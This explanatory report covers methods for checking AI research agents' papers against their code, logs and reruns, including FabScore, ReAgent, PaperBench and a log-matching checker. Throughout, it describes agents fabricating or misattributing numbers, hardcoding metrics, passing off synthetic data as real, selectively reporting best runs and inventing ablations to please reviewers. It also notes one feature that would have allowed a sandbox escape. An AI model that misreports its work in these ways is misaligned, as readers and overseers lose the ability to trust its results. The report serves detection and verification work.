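# Rerunning AI agents' experiments to check the results they report

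## What is being checked, and why is reading the paper not enough?

An AI research agent is a program that uses a large language model to propose an idea, write code to test it, run the code and write a paper about the outcome. Machine learning experiments run entirely on computers, so an agent can do all of this without a person stepping in. Readers of the paper did not watch the work and may never open the files behind it. To check the paper, someone compares each statement in it, called a claim, with what the agent's code does and what its runs produced. Most claims are single numbers in a table, figure or sentence, but the name of a dataset or the description of a training step can also be a claim.

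Rerunning agents' experiments is a new practice because papers written by agents are new. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, presented what they called the first comprehensive framework for fully automatic scientific discovery, at a cost of less than $15 per paper. They checked one sample paper by hand and found that the numbers in its main results table matched the experiment logs, correctly rounded to three decimal places. But the same paper named V100 graphics processors when the experiments had used H100s, and it presented a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement" on a measure where lower is better. In February 2025, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) reported an independent test of the system on twelve ideas about energy-efficient recommender systems. Five failed because of coding errors. The other seven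 led to manuscripts, four of which contained incorrect or hallucinated numbers. The test was small and used one dataset and a 2024 language model, so its error rates are out of date, but papers by agents from 2026 still contain the same kinds of error.

### From a run to a table

The files an experiment leaves behind are called artifacts in this field. They usually include code, configuration files that hold settings such as the learning rate, result files, and logs (records a program writes while it runs). Some projects also keep checkpoints, which are saved copies of the trained model. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) uses a public release of 135 agent submissions, each containing a paper, its LaTeX source and the agent's complete working directory. For some agents, the release also includes the full record of the agent's actions.

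In the simplest case, a number in the paper comes directly from a run's output. In one of those submissions, a program wrote the value 0.87487 to an output file under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits", and the paper gives the half-chain entropy as 0.8749 bits. The quantity is the same, and the values agree after rounding.

The AI Scientist goes through more steps between experiment and paper. After each experiment, a coding assistant called Aider receives the results and takes notes in the style of a laboratory journal. It then plans the next experiment, for up to five rounds. When the experiments are finished, it edits a plotting script and adds a note on what each plot contains. It then uses the notes and plots to fill in a blank conference template section by section. The model therefore writes the results section partly from its own earlier summaries, and it can introduce an error each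 time it restates a number.

Lu and colleagues prompted the assistant to use only real experimental results, but such an instruction does not always prevent invented ones. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, explicitly told their writing agent not to include nonexistent results, yet its papers still described auxiliary experiments that it had never run. They found that giving the agent a structured summary of its results, with a detailed description of each setting, was particularly important. Even then, some invented material remained, mostly in the ablations (tests that remove one component of a method at a time) and the analysis, which readers check less closely than the main table.

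### Where the path breaks

Agents sometimes report numbers that no run produced. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 800 agent runs on research tasks from seven scientific fields. In one run, the agent estimated how much energy a neural network uses before and after pruning, which removes some of its connections. The agent's report gives about 596 picojoules for a network with half its connections removed, but the output file gives 1,191.4, the same as for the unpruned network. No code had computed the saving. The agent had halved the number while writing the report because it assumed that hardware would skip the missing connections.

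Misattribution is harder to spot because the paper reports a real value from the agent's files, but under the wrong experiment, metric or run. One paper that Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined gives 0.1000 as the result for a "matched raw-sensor encoder". That value appears 24 times in the agent's files, so a plain text search would not have caught the error. The entry whose context fits best is a configuration setting, and human annotators judged that the value was present but did not belong to the reported result.

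In a method mismatch, the code does something other than what the paper describes. Beel and colleagues asked the AI Scientist to study e-fold cross-validation, which tests a model on several splits of the data and chooses the number of splits, *e*, to save energy. The plan was to try *e* at 2, 3, 4 and 5, but the code kept it at 2 throughout. The system also failed to rerun the standard method for comparison, and the new method appeared more accurate, which its design makes impossible. Miyai and colleagues report a less obvious example, in which a paper describes a processing step that the code includes as an option but the experiments never used.

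The data may also differ from what the paper describes. *FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, presents a framework in which a coding agent inspects and runs the code behind a paper. It describes a submission to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI systems as main authors. Under a heading about real datasets, the submission reports a 15–30% relative improvement in F1-score, a measure of detection accuracy. Its repository contains no such comparison on any real dataset. The scores are constants in the code, near a comment about creating synthetic data "for demonstration". In other cases, the calculation is real but the inputs are invented. An agent in Fei and colleagues' collection needed figures from a published trial for a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results. It could not read the tables, which were images, so it filled in averages from assumed baselines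 and computed effect sizes and confidence intervals from them. The intervals did come from a run, but some of the data used in that run was made up.

Every number in a paper can be correct even when the results are selectively reported. Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise a 2026 case study called InnovationEval, in which agents carried out many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Without the selection that the task's rules did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a study of hidden errors in AI scientist systems, describes a related problem in which an agent computes several metrics and reports only the ones that look good.

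All of these breaks can happen without any intent to deceive. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) list planning errors, failed runs and incomplete code among the unintentional causes. Chen and colleagues use "fabrication" for any conflict between a paper and its code or results, whatever the cause, so their fabrication figures can include unintentional errors.

### What a reader of the paper cannot see

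One paper by FARS, a fully automated research system from 2026, includes a table that lists a gain of about 10 percentage points in true positive rate, the share of real cases that a detector catches. The project's results file, RESULTS.json, lists a gain of 2.2 points for the same configuration. Chen and colleagues, who report the case, say that no result file in the repository supports a value near 10 for any of the variants. Readers cannot notice the problem from the number alone, because a ten-point gain is ordinary for a machine learning paper. Anyone who opens the results file can find the discrepancy without running any code.

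Fei and colleagues describe a report that received full marks (1.0) on every dimension from an automated grader, which was a language model. The task concerned historical texts on heredity, and the agent, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had scored features of two texts. It reported a robustness check in which it cross-validated the scores by cataloguing 30 environmental annotations in one text and 14 hereditarian assertions in the other. The code contains no such catalogue. It defines 10 features of one kind and 11 of the other, each with a value of 0, 0.5 or 1 that the agent assigned by hand. The agent also reported that it had coded both texts "in full", although the downloads had arrived truncated.

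This was text analysis, not a machine learning experiment, and Fei and colleagues chose it to illustrate a type of failure, so it doesn't show how often graders make this mistake. But the reason for the mistake applies more generally. The grader never compared the report with the executed code, and a fluent description of a step reads the same whether or not the step was run.

Reviewers who see only the text are in the same position. The AI Scientist's built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts in Beel and colleagues' test, largely for sound reasons such as the single small dataset, but it missed the flawed results. The AI reviewers at Agents4Science raised concerns about fewer than one in seven of the conflicts that Chen and colleagues' checker detected. Review can even prompt fabrication. When an AI reviewer in Miyai and colleagues' study complained of too few ablation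 studies, the writing agent often invented some, and the review score went up. A human reviewer without the result files could not have caught this either.

### Checks and verdicts

The checker is the ordinary program or other AI agent that carries out a check and gives a verdict. In a static check, it reads the code and files and looks for conflicts with the paper, without running anything. In a log check, it compares the reported numbers with outputs saved from earlier runs. In a rerun, it executes the original agent's code again, with the method unchanged, and compares the new output with the paper. Studies use different terms for these checks. Chen and colleagues treat the comparison with logs as part of static analysis, and Shen and colleagues call the rerun "dynamic" verification.

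A rerun can miss a problem that is obvious in the code, even though it sounds like the strictest of these. Another Agents4Science submission reports a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5%, where success means reaching the goal of a task within a step limit. Its evaluation script starts from a fixed rate of 0.85 and uses a random number generator to simulate the metric. Rerunning the script would give a rate close to 85% again, so the claim would appear to hold. A checker would have to read the script to see that the rate does not come from counting successes.

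Reading the code is not enough either. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that an agent that merely wrote plausible code can leave the same final repository as one that really obtained the number. Telling them apart requires evidence from execution, so Shen and colleagues combine static checks with reruns. Checking the logs is often the quickest way to get this evidence, as the FARS case shows, but it works only if the logs are complete and come from the code that the paper describes.

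Any check on a claim has three possible outcomes. The claim is verified if the evidence supports it, as with the AI Scientist's main table, and contradicted if the evidence conflicts with it, as with the FARS gain. It is unverifiable if the evidence does not settle the matter. Some studies divide these outcomes further. Chen and colleagues, for instance, split contradicted claims by whether the conflict lies in the data, the procedure or the result.

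Unverifiable claims do not count as false. Shen and colleagues set aside 92 of the 188 agent-generated repositories they started with as unverifiable, most of them because a dataset or model checkpoint was unavailable. A missing file is a reason to doubt a number, but does not prove it wrong. Alfaqeeh and colleagues make the same point about values that appear nowhere in an agent's files, since the agent may have computed a value without saving it. The verdict can therefore depend on how much of the record survives. Fei and colleagues could reject the catalogue in the heredity report because they had the agent's whole execution log, in which the word "robustness" appears only while the agent is drafting the report. With only the code, a careful checker would have had to call the catalogue unverifiable.

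### Rerunning is not reproducing

Related research gives an agent a published paper, usually by human authors, and asks it to reproduce the results. Examples are PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark that Shen and colleagues discuss, and *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine learning papers. The agent has to write code or adapt what it can find, so the outcome largely measures its skill. If it fails, the paper may be wrong, but the paper may also omit a detail, or the agent may not be good enough.

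A rerun uses the existing code, and the checker must not change the method. Shen and colleagues allow only minor compatibility fixes, such as correcting a file path. If the new number differs from the reported one, the difference counts against the report unless random variation, missing files or a changed software environment can explain it. A fresh implementation cannot show that the agent ran the experiment its paper describes, because it may reach the published figure even if the original code did something else.

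An agent that reproduces someone else's paper also makes claims of its own, and these need checking too. *RECLAIM* uses another AI agent to audit them. The auditor is instructed to open each file that the first agent cites, confirm that the value is there, find the command that produced it, and search the code for the same value typed in by hand.

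## How does a harness rerun the code and reach a verdict?

A harness is the program that sets up a machine, runs the code, collects the output and passes it to the checker. Someone who reruns an experiment by hand makes many small decisions, such as which command to start with, whether to install a missing library and what to do when a file does not load. A harness needs a rule for each of these decisions, and a different rule can change the verdict from failed to undecided.

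### One script on a clean machine

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is an early model, though it was built for another purpose. It asked AI agents to replicate 20 machine learning papers from 2024 without access to the original code. Starace and colleagues faced the same problem as anyone who checks an agent's own paper, because an agent can hand in numbers that its code never produced.

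They therefore separated the agent's work from the run that is graded. Each submission must contain a script called reproduce.sh, which runs all the code needed to produce the results. When the agent's attempt ends, the harness copies the submission to a new virtual machine with a standard Ubuntu 24.04 system and one A10 graphics processor. It runs the script there for up to 12 hours. The run produces result files, plots and a log called reproduce.log. A language model then grades the outcome.

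The grader marks each of a list of small requirements as pass or fail, and the files it receives depend on the type of requirement. For Code Development requirements, it reads the source code and the script to judge whether the code correctly implements some part of the method. For Execution requirements, it also reads the log to judge whether a certain step ran. For Result Match requirements, it reads the script, the log and the files that the run created or changed, but not the source code, to judge whether the outcome agrees with the paper. The harness identifies those result files by a modification time later than the start of the rerun, so it leaves out any results table that the agent prepared earlier. A submission without a reproduce.sh script scores zero on every Execution and Result Match requirement.

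The time rule excludes old results, but it doesn't catch a program that writes a new file containing an accuracy figure typed into its code. The grader can't see the source code when it judges the match, so it could notice the trick only when checking one of the other requirements. Starace and colleagues write that they cannot yet rule out loopholes in such a large set of requirements.

Besides old results, a used machine may contain changes the agent made while working, such as a library it installed by hand, an environment variable it set or a file it edited outside its submission. If the script depends on one of these changes, it will run on that machine and fail on any other. Inspect Evals' *PaperBench*, an adaptation of the benchmark, at first ran the script in the same sandbox (an isolated environment) where the agent had worked. Its documentation warned that leftover packages, variables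 and modified files might affect the results. A later version scores the submission as a separate task in a fresh sandbox.

The adaptation also dropped a feature that let agents test their script before submitting it. The feature would also have let an agent send commands to the host machine and escape its sandbox, which would defeat the purpose of using a clean machine.

When the script fails on a clean machine, the result may be false, or the script may just be incomplete. PaperBench does not have to distinguish these cases, because it counts an incomplete script as a failed replication. The difference matters a great deal when checking a finished paper. A finished paper also may not include a reproduce.sh, so the checker often has to work out which command produces which number.

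### From a list of numbers to six verdicts

In FabScore, the framework by Chen and colleagues, a coding agent checks reported results in four stages: extraction, static analysis, execution and verdict.

During extraction, the agent lists the claims. It copies every number in the tables with its row and column headings, counts each figure as one claim, and adds numerical results from the text of the results section unless a table already contains them. It leaves out settings such as the batch size, along with sentences whose only number is a setting. The instructions' example is an error that "became negligible by epoch 5", where the 5 belongs to the training schedule. This stage produced 6,978 claims from 144 papers, or about 48 per paper.

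In the static analysis, the agent reads the paper and the repository without running anything. It can settle some claims at this stage because the code plainly contradicts the paper or a saved result plainly supports it. Small differences in the code can matter. Suppose a paper describes two random changes to its training images, each with a probability of 0.3. If the code uses one if/elif chain, no image gets both changes, whereas with two separate if statements, 9% of images do. Chen and colleagues instruct the agent to distinguish these structures before it judges a stated probability.

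If the code clearly shows a conflict in the method, the claim fails without a run. If the doubt is about the number itself and a script in the repository could test it, the agent must send the claim to execution, even when a saved file looks suspicious. The agent also suggests which files and commands to try.

Each claim that reaches the execution stage gets its own session. The agent first looks through the existing artifacts, including output from earlier sessions, so one training run can be enough to check a whole table. To reuse a file, the agent must name it and explain how it matches the exact claim and why it is sufficient. A file from a different execution path does not qualify. If no file qualifies, the agent runs the smallest command that would settle the claim and compares the new output with the paper.

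If the command needs a missing file, such as a model checkpoint or the data behind a plot, the agent must find the script in the repository that should create the file and try to run it before giving a verdict. The agent may not edit the paper's source files, and it saves new output in a separate folder.

In FabScore, the agent can reuse old files, so a claim can pass the execution stage and be marked "verified" without the code running again. The records show whether the agent ran any code, because it creates a file of command output only if it ran a command from the repository. The rule for figures is stricter. A saved image could come from a previous experiment, so the agent has to find the data behind the plot or regenerate it.

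At the end, each claim has one of six verdicts:

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Code, saved results or a new run support the claim | A results file contains the reported value for the same model and metric |
| Data fabrication | The paper and the code disagree about the data | The paper describes real-world data, but the code generates synthetic data |
| Experiment fabrication | The paper and the code disagree about the procedure | The paper names one model, but the code uses another |
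| Result fabrication | Data and procedure agree, but the number does not | The reported value belongs to a different run |
| No code files | The repository has neither code nor records for the claim | No script or log matches a row of a table |
| Insufficient evidence | Some evidence exists, but it does not settle the claim | A file contains the number, but no script explains where it came from |

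In this report's terms, the three kinds of fabrication are contradicted claims, and the last two verdicts apply to unverifiable claims. The agent can also return "Error", which is not a judgment of the paper, for problems outside the repository, such as a timeout or a missing graphics processor.

A claim can be wrong in several ways at once. For example, a paper may report an F1-score on a real dataset when its code generates synthetic data, computes the score with a faulty formula, and prints a different value from the one in the paper. FabScore records this as a single data fabrication, because it ranks data conflicts above experiment conflicts, and experiment conflicts above result conflicts. This order follows the experiment from input to output, so the label marks the earliest failure. The count of result fabrications therefore excludes wrong numbers that also involve a data or experiment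 conflict, and so understates how often reported numbers differ from the code's output.

Chen and colleagues also set rules for borderline cases between two labels. If the code produces its metric with a random number generator, the verdict is experiment fabrication, even though the output is synthetic, because the dataset is not at issue. If the data and procedure match the paper, any wrong number is a result fabrication, even when it is a hundred times too large. The agent has to find a fault in the method in the code before it can use the other label, even if a very large error might suggest one.

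Missing code alone never counts as fabrication. To call a claim fabricated, the agent needs visible code or output that contradicts the paper. If it finds none, it must choose one of the unverifiable labels. The exception is when a paper names a dataset or model that never existed at its stated source, such as Hugging Face, a site where researchers share both. No experiment could have used it, so the claim counts as fabricated. If the dataset existed but has since disappeared, the evidence is insufficient.

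Most of the wrong numbers that FabScore found could be detected without rerunning the code. Of 206 result fabrications, 85.9% conflicted with stored logs or other saved files and 10.2% with the output of a new run. A language model sorted these cases by cause, so the shares are approximate. They also partly reflect FabScore's design, because its agent looks at saved files before it runs anything.

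### Contracts, targets and reruns

ReAgent, the framework by Shen and colleagues, uses two AI agents in its rerun stage. The Review Agent decides what to test and assesses the evidence, and the Reproduce Agent runs the code.

Before any code runs, ReAgent turns the paper's claims into what Shen and colleagues call claim contracts. Each contract is a structured record of one claim, listing its type, the parts of the method involved, the dataset, the metric, the experimental settings, the reported result and where the claim appears in the paper. A number like 0.87 could match dozens of values in a repository, but few of them will also match the dataset, metric and settings.

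ReAgent then reads the repository, starting with the README, the configuration files and the scripts that launch the experiments, which show how the project runs. Next it reads the code that implements the method, loads the parameters and computes the metrics. It links each contract to its modules, datasets, settings and metrics.

Many conflicts show up at this point. Shen and colleagues list seven kinds that a checker can find without running code. Three appeared in the earlier examples: typed-in results, synthetic data and algorithms that differ from the description. The others are methods missing from the repository, modules that never run, settings that the code leaves out or fixes at arbitrary values, and test data or labels that leak into training, tuning or the choice of random seed.

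For claims that need a run, ReAgent writes an executable target that specifies the resources required, the output to expect and the evidence to collect. The Review Agent develops this target into a plan with a stopping point, and the Reproduce Agent prepares the software, obtains the datasets where it can and starts the experiment. ReAgent records the resulting number with the command, model configuration, dataset, time and file location, so that a reader can trace the number to a particular run. Without this information, the checker could misattribute results in the same way as the agent whose paper it is checking.

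After each round, the Review Agent decides whether the evidence is sufficient. If it is not, the agent looks for missing or conflicting evidence and may try running the code another way or request a further experiment. The process ends when ReAgent has tested all the executable claims well enough or has used up its budget. ReAgent also watches for repeated failures and long inactivity so that one broken script does not use up the whole budget.

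A tested claim gets one of four outcomes. It is Matched if the run supports the reported result, Mismatched if the run conflicts with it, and Blocked if missing or unusable files prevented a proper test. The fourth outcome is Not Reproduced, but the paper's main text does not define exactly how it differs from Mismatched and Blocked.

### Why 30.66 did not contradict 32.24

One case in Shen and colleagues' study shows how Blocked works. One repository lists a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 32.24 decibels, which measures how closely an image matches a reference; higher is better. The value was supposed to come from an optimisation pipeline that uses seven random seeds, the starting values for a program's random choices. ReAgent's static check found that the documented workflow and the code matched the method in the paper.

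The rerun gave 30.66 decibels, a difference of 1.58 from the reported value. Because the scale is logarithmic, that means roughly 44% more squared error on a single image, far too much to come from rounding. A harness that only compared the two numbers would have marked the claim as contradicted.

But ReAgent could run only the evaluation stage. The complete pipeline needed a checkpoint called PFCNet.pth, and the file with that name was an HTML page. This can happen when a download link leads to an error or login page and the program saves that page under the expected name, although the paper does not say what went wrong here. The generation step therefore failed, and 30.66 did not measure the same quantity again. ReAgent called the claim Blocked.

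The Blocked verdict leaves open whether the pipeline can reach 32.24. It might fall short even with a working checkpoint. If the full pipeline had run with all seven seeds and returned 30.66, the verdict would have been Mismatched, unless random variation could explain the gap. The verdict also includes the reason for the failure, so the next checker knows to replace one file and try again.

A check for missing files might not have caught the problem, because a file with the right name was in the right folder. ReAgent had to investigate why the pipeline failed. A less careful agent could have stopped at 30.66, since the evaluation script ran and produced a plausible number.

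### What counts as a claim

PaperBench starts from a list of requirements for each paper, which two engineers drafted and revised with one of the paper's authors over several weeks. This much care makes it possible for a requirement to describe a finding instead of a number. For example, one requirement is that removing a certain component lowers the average F1-score in all the model and dataset combinations, so a rerun could produce slightly different scores and still pass. But only 566 of the 8,316 requirements, about 7%, concern results, and the others give partial credit for code and execution. Weeks of expert work would also be hard to justify for a paper that an agent wrote for a few dollars.

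FabScore extracts claims automatically and gives every number equal weight. One faulty evaluation script can count as 40 fabrications if it produced a table of 40 values, but as only one if it produced a single headline number. Papers with large tables therefore have more influence on any rate calculated across all claims.

The extraction rules also exclude some errors from the check. The AI Scientist paper that named the wrong graphics processors would not fail for that, because hardware counts as part of the setup. The agent doesn't extract numbers from the abstract, so the check would miss an abstract that overstates a result the table reports correctly. The check can detect a wrong dataset or method only through the results that depend on it.

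ReAgent's contracts can also cover statements about the method, so a component the paper describes can fail the check even if no number in the paper refers to it. But Shen and colleagues evaluate the repository as a whole, and a single inconsistency makes the whole repository inconsistent. The 40 wrong values would therefore lead to the same verdict as one misreported setting that barely affects the results.

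### What the checker may repair

Old or untidy code often fails for reasons unrelated to the paper's claims, such as a path that points to a folder on the original machine or a library that has changed. These trivial faults can stop the rerun if the checker repairs nothing. But if it repairs too much, the new number comes partly from the checker's own code and no longer tests the original experiment.

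PaperBench runs the script as the agent left it, which is fair because the benchmark's instructions tell the agent in advance that its script must run. FabScore's agent may choose its own commands and regenerate missing files but may not change the source code. ReAgent allows small compatibility fixes but no changes to the method or the reported algorithm.

Simplifying a test also changes the method. Another repository in Shen and colleagues' study reports raising AUROC, a measure of how well a model separates two classes, from 99.31 to 99.42 on a task called Anchorage. ReAgent ran the official evaluation and obtained 99.42. Codex, a general-purpose coding agent tested for comparison, used a simplified procedure to save computation and wrongly concluded that nobody could verify the improvement. The claimed gain was only 0.11 points, which is too small for a rough substitute for the official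 evaluation to confirm or rule out.

The repair rules matter most when the code crashes. FabScore counts a crash from a fundamental defect in the code as experiment fabrication, on the grounds that code that does not run could not have produced the reported numbers. This holds if the code would also have crashed on the original machine. If it ran there with an older library, the new environment is at fault. Shen and colleagues list obsolete dependencies among the problems that can prevent a rerun even when the implementation is correct. FabScore labels environment problems as Error, but the agent has to recognise them without patching the source file to test its diagnosis. With a record of the original library versions, it could often tell whether the code or the environment caused the crash.

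### How missing evidence counts

In PaperBench, a requirement fails if its result does not appear in the rerun. The agent knew that it had to supply a working script, and the score measures what it delivered, so there is no need for an "unknown" category.

FabScore and ReAgent give different verdicts when the repository lacks a method that the paper describes. Chen and colleagues call the related results unverifiable, while Shen and colleagues call the gap an omitted implementation and count it as an inconsistency between the paper and its code. Both choices are defensible. A missing module does not prove that a number is false, but a repository that is supposed to contain the paper's method does not support the paper without it. The same gap therefore raises the failure rate from one tool and not the other, which matters when comparing the two rates.

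The tools' verdicts are more similar when a checkpoint is missing or broken. In the PSNR case, FabScore's agent would have had to look for a script that could regenerate the checkpoint and, if that failed, return "insufficient evidence", which is close to Blocked. But its instructions list a corrupted dataset file as an example of data fabrication. Taken literally, they would require the agent to label the claim fabricated if the HTML page had replaced a dataset instead of a checkpoint, although the same faulty download could cause either problem.

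Shen and colleagues also drop ReAgent's finer distinctions when they measure the accuracy of its rerun stage. They ask only whether the execution evidence supports the claim, and only Matched counts as yes. The repository with the broken checkpoint therefore counts as a no, as does one whose rerun contradicted the paper, though the audit report still lists these outcomes separately.

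## Can numbers be checked against logs without a rerun?

For most of the wrong numbers it found, FabScore's agent established the error by reading saved files, but it needed a language model to judge each claim. An ordinary program could compare a paper with its logs more cheaply and would give the same answer every time. Someone would first have to write exact rules for when a number in a paper matches a number in a file.

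### Why a search for the number fails

By the simplest definition, a number is supported if it appears somewhere in the agent's files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested a search for such matches and found that 87–95% of unsupported numbers pass, where "unsupported" covers both misattributed values and values with no source in the files. Sound claims pass too, so passing is only weak evidence that a number is supported.

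A misattributed number passes the check because it is a real value from the project's files. Other wrong numbers pass by coincidence. A long project can produce thousands of results, and a reported value of 0.87 matches anything from 0.865 to 0.875. If a folder contains 1,000 scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, about ten of them will match any two-decimal number. To measure how often this happens, Alfaqeeh and colleagues shifted reported values by seven units in the last digit, so that every one was wrong. A search of the files still found a match for 88% of them.

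The papers in their study come from a benchmark that Lee, Kim and colleagues built with scientists from US national laboratories (*Into the Unknown*, 2026). In it, agents write follow-up papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and scientific machine learning. The task instructions required the numbers in a paper to trace to a log entry, so the errors occurred despite an explicit rule.

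### What the checker compares

Alfaqeeh and colleagues replaced the search with a program that also checks whether the matching entry describes the same quantity as the paper. The program uses no language model.

The checker first collects the claims. It reads the paper's LaTeX source, fills in values that the agent inserted through macros, and removes the bibliography. It keeps every number that has at least two significant digits and a decimal point, percent sign or scientific exponent. It skips whole numbers because most of them are counts, indices or years. It would therefore miss the error in one paper in the benchmark, which claimed 400 training epochs when its logs showed 320.

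Each claim also has a context, which the checker uses to identify what the number refers to. The context is the surrounding 160 characters for a number in a sentence, or the row label, column header and caption for a number in a table.

Next, the checker collects evidence from data files such as JSON and CSV, logs, program output and plain text. It ignores the paper itself, the code and any Markdown notes, because an agent can write a number in them without having run anything. An early version mistakenly indexed text copies of the finished papers, so a paper's numbers could be checked against the paper itself. Alfaqeeh and colleagues noticed this while labeling their first sample and corrected it.

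The checker turns every number in an evidence file into an entry with a short description. In a JSON file, the description is the chain of names that leads to the value. In a CSV file, it is the column header and the first fields of the row, and in a log, it is the whole line. The checker marks bulk data, such as a list of more than 20 numbers or a CSV file with more than 200 rows, and leaves it out of the later steps because papers rarely quote a single value from such data.

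### From a match to a verdict

An entry *e* matches a claim *c* if its value rounds to the reported number:

$$\min_{\lambda \in \Lambda_c} |\lambda u_e - v_c| \le \delta_c, \qquad \delta_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,10^{-d_c}\,(1+10^{-9})$$

Here $v_c$ is the number in the paper, $u_e$ is the number in the file, and $d_c$ is how many decimal places the paper gives. The tolerance $\delta_c$ is half a unit in the last reported digit, plus a tiny allowance for how computers store decimals. The factor $\lambda$ is normally 1. For percentages, the set $\Lambda_c$ contains both 1 and 100, so 8.04% can match 0.0804.

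The checker then scores how well the description of each matching entry fits the claim's context:

$$s(c,e) = \frac{n_{\text{shared}}}{\sqrt{n_{\text{all}} \times n_{\text{claim}}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{claim}}$ is the number of different content words around the claim, $n_{\text{shared}}$ is how many of them also occur in the entry's description or file path, and $n_{\text{all}}$ is the number of different content words in both places combined. This total keeps an entry with a very long description from scoring well just because it contains many common words. The claim's score, $S(c)$, is the highest score among its matching entries.

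Suppose a claim has nine content words around it and an entry has four. If they share three words, there are ten different words in total, and the score is 3 / √(10 × 9), or about 0.32. If they share only one, there are twelve different words, and the score is about 0.10. That is below the checker's minimum of 0.12, so one shared word would not be enough here.

A high score can still be a coincidence. In a large grid of similar results with similar names, almost any plausible number will match an entry with suitable words. The checker therefore repeats the matching and scoring with up to ten decoys, which keep the claim's context but change its value:

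$$v_{c^{(k)}} = v_c + k \cdot 10^{-d_c}, \qquad k \in \{\pm 2, \pm 4, \pm 6, \pm 8, \pm 10\}$$

For a reported 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593 in steps of 0.0002, leaving out 0.4583 itself. The checker drops any decoy whose sign differs from the claim's. It then works out how the real value ranks among the decoys:

$$p(c) = \frac{1 + \text{number of decoys with } S(c^{(k)}) \ge S(c)}{1 + \text{number of decoys}}$$

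With ten decoys, $p(c)$ is 1/11 (about 0.09) if the real value outscores them all, and 2/11 (about 0.18) if one decoy scores as high. The limit is 0.1, so the real value has to outscore every decoy.

| Verdict | Condition | Basic verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | $S(c) \ge 0.12$ and $p(c) \le 0.1$ | Verified |
| Unattributed | An entry matches, but the claim fails at least one of the two tests | Unverifiable |
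| Untraced | No entry outside the bulk data matches | Unverifiable |

The checker cannot mark a claim as contradicted. At most, it could leave the inflated gain in the FARS paper uncertified, and someone would still have to open the results file to find the conflict.

### Two worked examples

The entropy value of 0.8749 bits matches two entries. The better match, "half_chain_entropy_bits", differs from the reported number by 0.00003, within the tolerance of 0.00005, and its name shares words with the paper's sentence. The score is 0.38, no decoy scores as high, and the checker certifies the claim.

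The 0.1000 reported for the raw-sensor encoder matches 24 entries. The best match, the configuration setting, scores only 0.11, so the claim stays unattributed.

The setting missed the threshold by only 0.01. Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed the threshold before they labeled any claims, so they can't have chosen it to exclude this case. But if the setting's name had shared one more word with the sentence, only the decoys could have excluded it, and they probably work less well for round numbers, because many more settings are exactly 0.1 than 0.1002.

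### Misattributed or missing

To test the checker, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. One annotator labeled all of them, and a second independently labeled 48. For each number, the annotators saw the surrounding text and the three best-matching entries, and could open other files. They did not see the checker's verdict.

Forty-five of the numbers were settings or extraction errors. The annotators traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right result. Another 47 appeared in the files only for a different experiment, metric, run or statistic, and 6 had no source in the files. The sample deliberately included extra claims that the checker had certified. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that about 81% of unsupported numbers are in the files but come from the wrong source.

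One paper reports a relative error of 0.045 for its proposed method, but the matching file entry is a standard deviation of 0.0453 from a different ablation run. Another reports the baseline's fidelity of 0.9992 as that of its proposed method. A third reports the result of a single seed as an average over three seeds.

The 81% figure may overstate how often agents copy the wrong value. If 88% of deliberately wrong numbers match something in the files, most invented numbers would too, and the annotators could have labeled them as coming from the wrong source. For example, one paper reports that a method increases the number of quantum gates by a factor of 1.57, but the matching entry is a timer reading of 1.57 seconds, which is unlikely to be where the agent got the number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found only a few matches with such unrelated lines, so misattribution is still the likelier explanation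 for most of the 47. Some of the 6 missing values are quoted from earlier literature, so they weren't necessarily invented.

The two annotators gave the same label to 45 of the 48 numbers they both examined. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.89. It was 0.75 before the first annotator changed four labels that broke the written rules. Both annotators belonged to the research team, so an outside panel might have labeled some numbers differently.

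Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that agents could avoid most of these errors by inserting values from result files instead of retyping them. This would prevent copying mistakes, but an agent could still insert the baseline's score in the row for its own method.

### Reliable but incomplete

Of the 85 claims the checker certified, 78 (92%, 95% confidence interval 84–97%) were traceable. In eight submissions that Alfaqeeh and colleagues set aside until the rules were final, 27 of 29 certified claims were traceable. A certified number is therefore very likely to come from the result that the paper describes.

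But the checker certifies only about 23% of claims, and most of the rest are sound too. Annotators judged 57% of the uncertified claims in the eight held-out submissions to be traceable, and 72% of those in the earlier sample, so assuming that an uncertified number is false would usually be wrong.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable claims that the checker had missed. In 13 cases, the checker found the correct entry but scored it slightly too low to count as a match, usually because the sentence contained several numbers and the extra words diluted the overlap. In 18 cases, a different entry scored higher, often a log line or one with a generic name. The other 6 came from dense grids of similar results, where the decoys matched equally well. Clearer names in the result files would probably have helped the checker trace some of these claims.

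The checker separates sound claims from misattributed ones mostly by using the word score. Adding this score to the plain search raises the share of accepted claims that are traceable from 77% to 92%. The decoys don't improve this share, and they cause the checker to miss more sound claims. But they help it catch deliberately wrong numbers, reducing the share it accepts from 18.9% to 1.3%. Invented numbers are probably rare in the labeled sample, so results on that sample show little of the decoy test's benefit.

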